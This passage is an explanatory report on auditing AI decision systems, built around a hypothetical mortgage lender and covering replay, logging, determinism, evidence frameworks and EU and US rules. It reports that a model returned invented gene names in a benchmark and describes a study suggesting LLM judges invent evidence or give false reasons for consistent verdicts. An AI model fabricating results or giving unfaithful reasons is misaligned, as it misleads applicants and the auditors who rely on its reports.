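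The second task is weaker evidence of error. Riasat told the models to consider both the p-value and the size of the difference, but the reference list ranks genes by p-value alone. GPT-5.2 chose only five of the 20 genes on that list, yet a model that followed the instructions could reasonably have chosen different ones. Another task asked for genes with an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less. Riasat reports that Claude failed to find them, but according to the paper's appendix the table contained none, so the correct answer was an empty list.

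Riasat also tested a second version of the top-20 instructions and treats the results as a measure of sensitivity to wording. Gemini's two lists had only three genes in common, while Claude's were identical. But under the second version, the models were supposed to rank mainly by the size of the difference, so a change in the list was appropriate. Claude's unchanged list, together with its zeros in the table, suggests it may not have used the data, perhaps because of a fault in how the table reached the model.

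The invented names are the clearest errors, because they are wrong under any reading of the instructions. Claude returned 20 of them per run, and they recurred across runs. Ten matching runs would have made the list look reliable, but checking the names against the table would have revealed the errors on the first run.

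## What auditors need from a decision system

Anyone with Claude's gene list and the original table could have found the invented names without rerunning the model. Much of an auditor's work likewise needs only good records, but some also requires a system that is deterministic, or stable when irrelevant details change.

### One complaint and four requests

Suppose the lender uses the hybrid system, in which a language model extracts the facts and code applies the rules. In March it denies an applicant because her credit score is 672. In June she complains that her score was 682, and that a neighbour with the same finances got a mortgage. An auditor can ask the lender for four things.

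| Request | Question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What did the system receive, and what did it decide? | Good logs |
| Replay | Does the same system still deny the same file? | Good logs and determinism |
| Explanation | Why did it deny her? | Readable rules, or experiments on the model |
| Like treatment | Do people with the same finances get the same decision? | Perturbation stability and little run-to-run noise |

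If the lender kept both the scanned credit report and the extracted score, the auditor may be able to settle the complaint just by comparing them. If the scan shows 682, the model misread it and the denial was wrong. If the scan shows 672, the applicant could still be right, because the credit bureau may have sent an outdated report. As Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, a log shows what the system received, not what it should have received. The auditor would have to check with the bureau.

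Suppose the scan does show 682, and the auditor replays the decision. A deterministic system will read 672 again and deny the loan again. The replay supports the lender's account of what ran in March and lets engineers study the fault, but it doesn't justify the denial. Solozobov gives an example from fraud detection, in which a payment should get a risk score of 0.85 but gets 0.62 because some of the customer's data is out of date. A replay from the stored data would give 0.62 every time.

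The code's part is easy to explain, since 672 is less than 680. Nobody can give a comparable reason for the model's misreading, but determinism makes it easier to investigate. The auditor can clean up a smudge on the scan and run the file again, and any change in the result must come from that edit. On a noisy system, each version of the scan would need many runs.

To check for like treatment, the auditor could put the neighbour's covering letter and document layout into the applicant's file and see whether the decision changes. A deterministic model can still respond to layout, so determinism doesn't guarantee like treatment. If the system can give different decisions on the same file, the auditor also needs to run both versions repeatedly to distinguish the effect of the changes from chance.

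### What to store for a replay

A replay needs more than the applicant's file.

| Item | For the loan | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every scan and form, the bureau's reply and the date | The bureau has since changed the score |
| Rules and weights | The rule code and the model's weights | A newer model reads the scan differently |
| Configuration | Prompt template, temperature, number format and permitted outputs | The auditor sends a different prompt |
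| Versions | Serving software, libraries, and the type and number of GPUs | Rounding changes a close choice |
| Seed | The starting value for any random draw | The draw gives another result |
| Batch | The make-up of each batch, unless the server is batch-invariant | The server adds numbers in a different order |
| Result | Extracted facts, token probabilities and the decision | The auditor has nothing to compare the replay with |

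The list is longer for an agent. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployed agent by its model, configuration, tools, credentials, operating environment, the person responsible for it, and the time when that set-up was in force. If several agents work together, the record must also cover how they communicate and which can delegate tasks. To replay a decision, the lender would also have to save every tool reply, because the tools may return something different by June.

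Most of these items stay the same for thousands of decisions, so the lender can store them once and put a reference in each record. The reference can be a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Solozobov's proposed record format also links the records in a chain, which usually means that each record includes a hash of the one before it. Someone who changed the March denial would then have to recompute the hash in every later record to hide the change.

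A lender that uses a hosted model can't store the weights. It can save the request, the reply, the seed and the exact version name, but it can replay a decision only while the provider keeps that version available and runs it the same way.

### When replay fails

If the provider has withdrawn the March model, the auditor can still check the decision against the policy. If the applicant's score was 672, the lender had to deny the loan, whatever a newer model does with the file. This works because the policy gives a definite answer. If a model had rated the application 58 out of 100 without a written rule, the auditor would have no correct answer to compare the rating with.

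The auditor can also replay part of the system. If the log contains the extracted score of 672 and the lender kept its code, the comparison with 680 will give the same result as in March. If the scan shows 682, the mistake must have happened before the comparison, either when the model read the scan or when the software passed the score on.

If the March model is still available but can give different answers to the same input, an auditor can rerun it to check whether its result was typical. Suppose the lender had let a language model decide from the whole file. If 100 reruns all produce a denial, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the chance of approval was at most 3%. If 45 of the 100 produce an approval, the applicant has a strong complaint, because the outcome was largely a matter of luck. These estimates apply to March only if the rest of the set-up is the same. For a one-word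 decision, the auditor could use a stored probability for DENY instead of reruns.

Reruns can't recover the particular rounding errors or random draw that produced the original result. If the model correctly reads the scan as 682 in 97 of 100 runs, the auditor learns that misreadings are rare but not what caused the misreading in March.

### What each type of system leaves behind

A log can contain enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. Solozobov's April 2026 framework treats these as separate tests. To judge a decision, an auditor also needs to know whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task, and whether someone should have overridden the decision.

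The framework lists six kinds of evidence and rates how well four types of system supply them. The rating is "yes" if the system produces the evidence by design, "partly" if the operator has to add logging or other tools, "no" if the evidence can't be recovered, and "hidden" if it exists inside the system but can't be extracted.

| Evidence | Coded rules | Rules with a trained model | Trained model with human review | Several AI agents |
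|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and context | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Decision logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| Cut-offs and boundaries | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Signs of decision quality | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hidden |
| Overrides and referrals | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Time and order of events | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share rated "yes" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

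The trained model in the third column is a conventional one, such as a credit-scoring model with fixed weights, and Solozobov assumes it is deterministic. The lender could therefore replay the model's decisions, yet the model supplies only one of the six kinds of evidence by design. Adding rules triples the score because the rules have readable cut-offs and record why they referred a case to a person, not because they make the system more deterministic.

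These figures are one researcher's judgments about types of system, not measurements of real logs. Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, coded rules get a "yes" for data and context, but a program saves its inputs only if someone codes it to. Changing that rating to "partly" would lower the score for coded rules from 0.83 to 0.67, which is still the highest. The order also stays the same if each "partly" counts as half a point, with scores of 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17.

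The score of zero for agents applies only to systems in which one agent divides a task among others and all of them use language models with randomly sampled outputs. Solozobov excludes simpler agents with fixed tools and limited actions, and the lender's loan agent is probably closer to these. The score also doesn't count logging that an operator adds.

Solozobov suggests that each agent also record the task it received, the limits it checked, the work it delegated and its result, with identifiers that connect the records. He estimates this would bring four of the six kinds of evidence up to "partly", or improve those already there, but the logic and boundaries would remain unavailable. An agent's stated reasons might not be what caused its action, so he wants ordinary software checks to back them up. The method would fail wherever an outside provider's model doesn't supply such records.

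### The same verdict for different reasons

Lenders and auditors may also use language models to check other systems' output. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether a model used this way gives the same verdict on repeated runs and whether it gives the same reasons.

The study used two invented personnel tasks, writing a performance review and a statement of an employee's career goals. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote 320 texts for 80 fictional employees. The same four models then judged all the texts at temperature zero, answering yes-or-no questions and giving a reason for each answer. Each judge assessed each text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 assessments.

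On average, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. To compare reasons, Shergadwala extracted the main number, quotation or claim from each and used software to group those with nearly the same meaning. The score is the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question | Runs with matching reasons |
|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
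| Is the review's tone constructive? | 71% |
| Does the review mention at least two projects? | 96% |
| Does the review include a required phrase about growth? | 99% |

A judge might count 185 words in a review on one run and 192 on another. Both are under 200, so the verdict stays the same, but at least one of the counts is wrong. The low score for the career statement is less worrying, because a judge might cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on the next, and both could be good evidence of an action-oriented style.

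Shergadwala suggests that judges invent evidence to support a verdict of "yes". The inconsistent word counts fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't test whether the verdict came before the evidence. It also measures whether verdicts repeat, not whether they are right. On one question, the judges agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52. Shergadwala attributes the low kappa to the large majority of identical answers and prefers another statistic, which gives 0.996. Neither statistic can show whether a judge would detect a text that fails, because nearly every text in the test passed.

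The same problem could affect explanations to applicants. Suppose a language model always denies the applicant with a score of 672 and a debt ratio of 38.5%, but gives the score as the reason on some runs and the debt ratio on others. The decision is correct and repeatable, but the second reason is false, because 38.5% is within the lender's limit. An applicant who believed it might spend a year paying off debts and still not qualify. The lender can avoid this by taking the reason from the code that made the comparison. Shergadwala similarly recommends using code for anything it can check exactly, such as a word count, and keeping language models for questions such as tone.

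### What European law requires

*LLM Output Drift* claims that financial regulators require proof of identical outputs. The European Union's AI Act does not require such proof in its articles on records and robustness, though other rules for finance might.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and monitor the system in use. *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, so a lender has considerable freedom in what to log and can meet these purposes without making it possible to replay a decision.

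The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* page recommends logs of individual model calls, identifiers for datasets, and a run identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, times and versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For the lender, that would mean also recording what the loan officer saw and did before the denial went out.

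Article 15 is more relevant to stability. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The most natural reading is that the level of performance has to hold up over time, which it can do even while individual decisions change between runs. The Commission's *Recital 74* page has the slightly broader phrase "should perform consistently", but recitals explain a law and don't create duties themselves. The Commission's summary of Article 15 also calls for resilience to errors and inconsistencies and for protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. This comes close to requiring perturbation stability, but it doesn't specify a set of changes or a maximum flip rate.

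Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that starts using its system in 2027 might therefore be exempt from both articles for years. If it later replaces the language model, it will have to determine whether that is a significant change.

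### US bank guidance and aviation

In April 2026, the US banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how banks should validate models before use, compare their output with real outcomes, and monitor and document them. It doesn't require determinism or replay. It mentions determinism only when it excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

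The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. So it seems to cover neither the lender's coded rule nor its language model, though it would cover the statistical model behind a credit score. It says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything out of scope. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

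Aviation is stricter about determinism. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. A neural network with fixed weights could meet such a requirement on suitable hardware, but its stability would need separate evidence, such as the proofs researchers have produced for small collision-avoidance networks.

The EU's Omnibus links aviation to the AI Act indirectly. When the Commission writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs and robustness. The existing aviation authorities and their certification procedures remain in place, so the aviation rules will determine how much stability a learned model must show.
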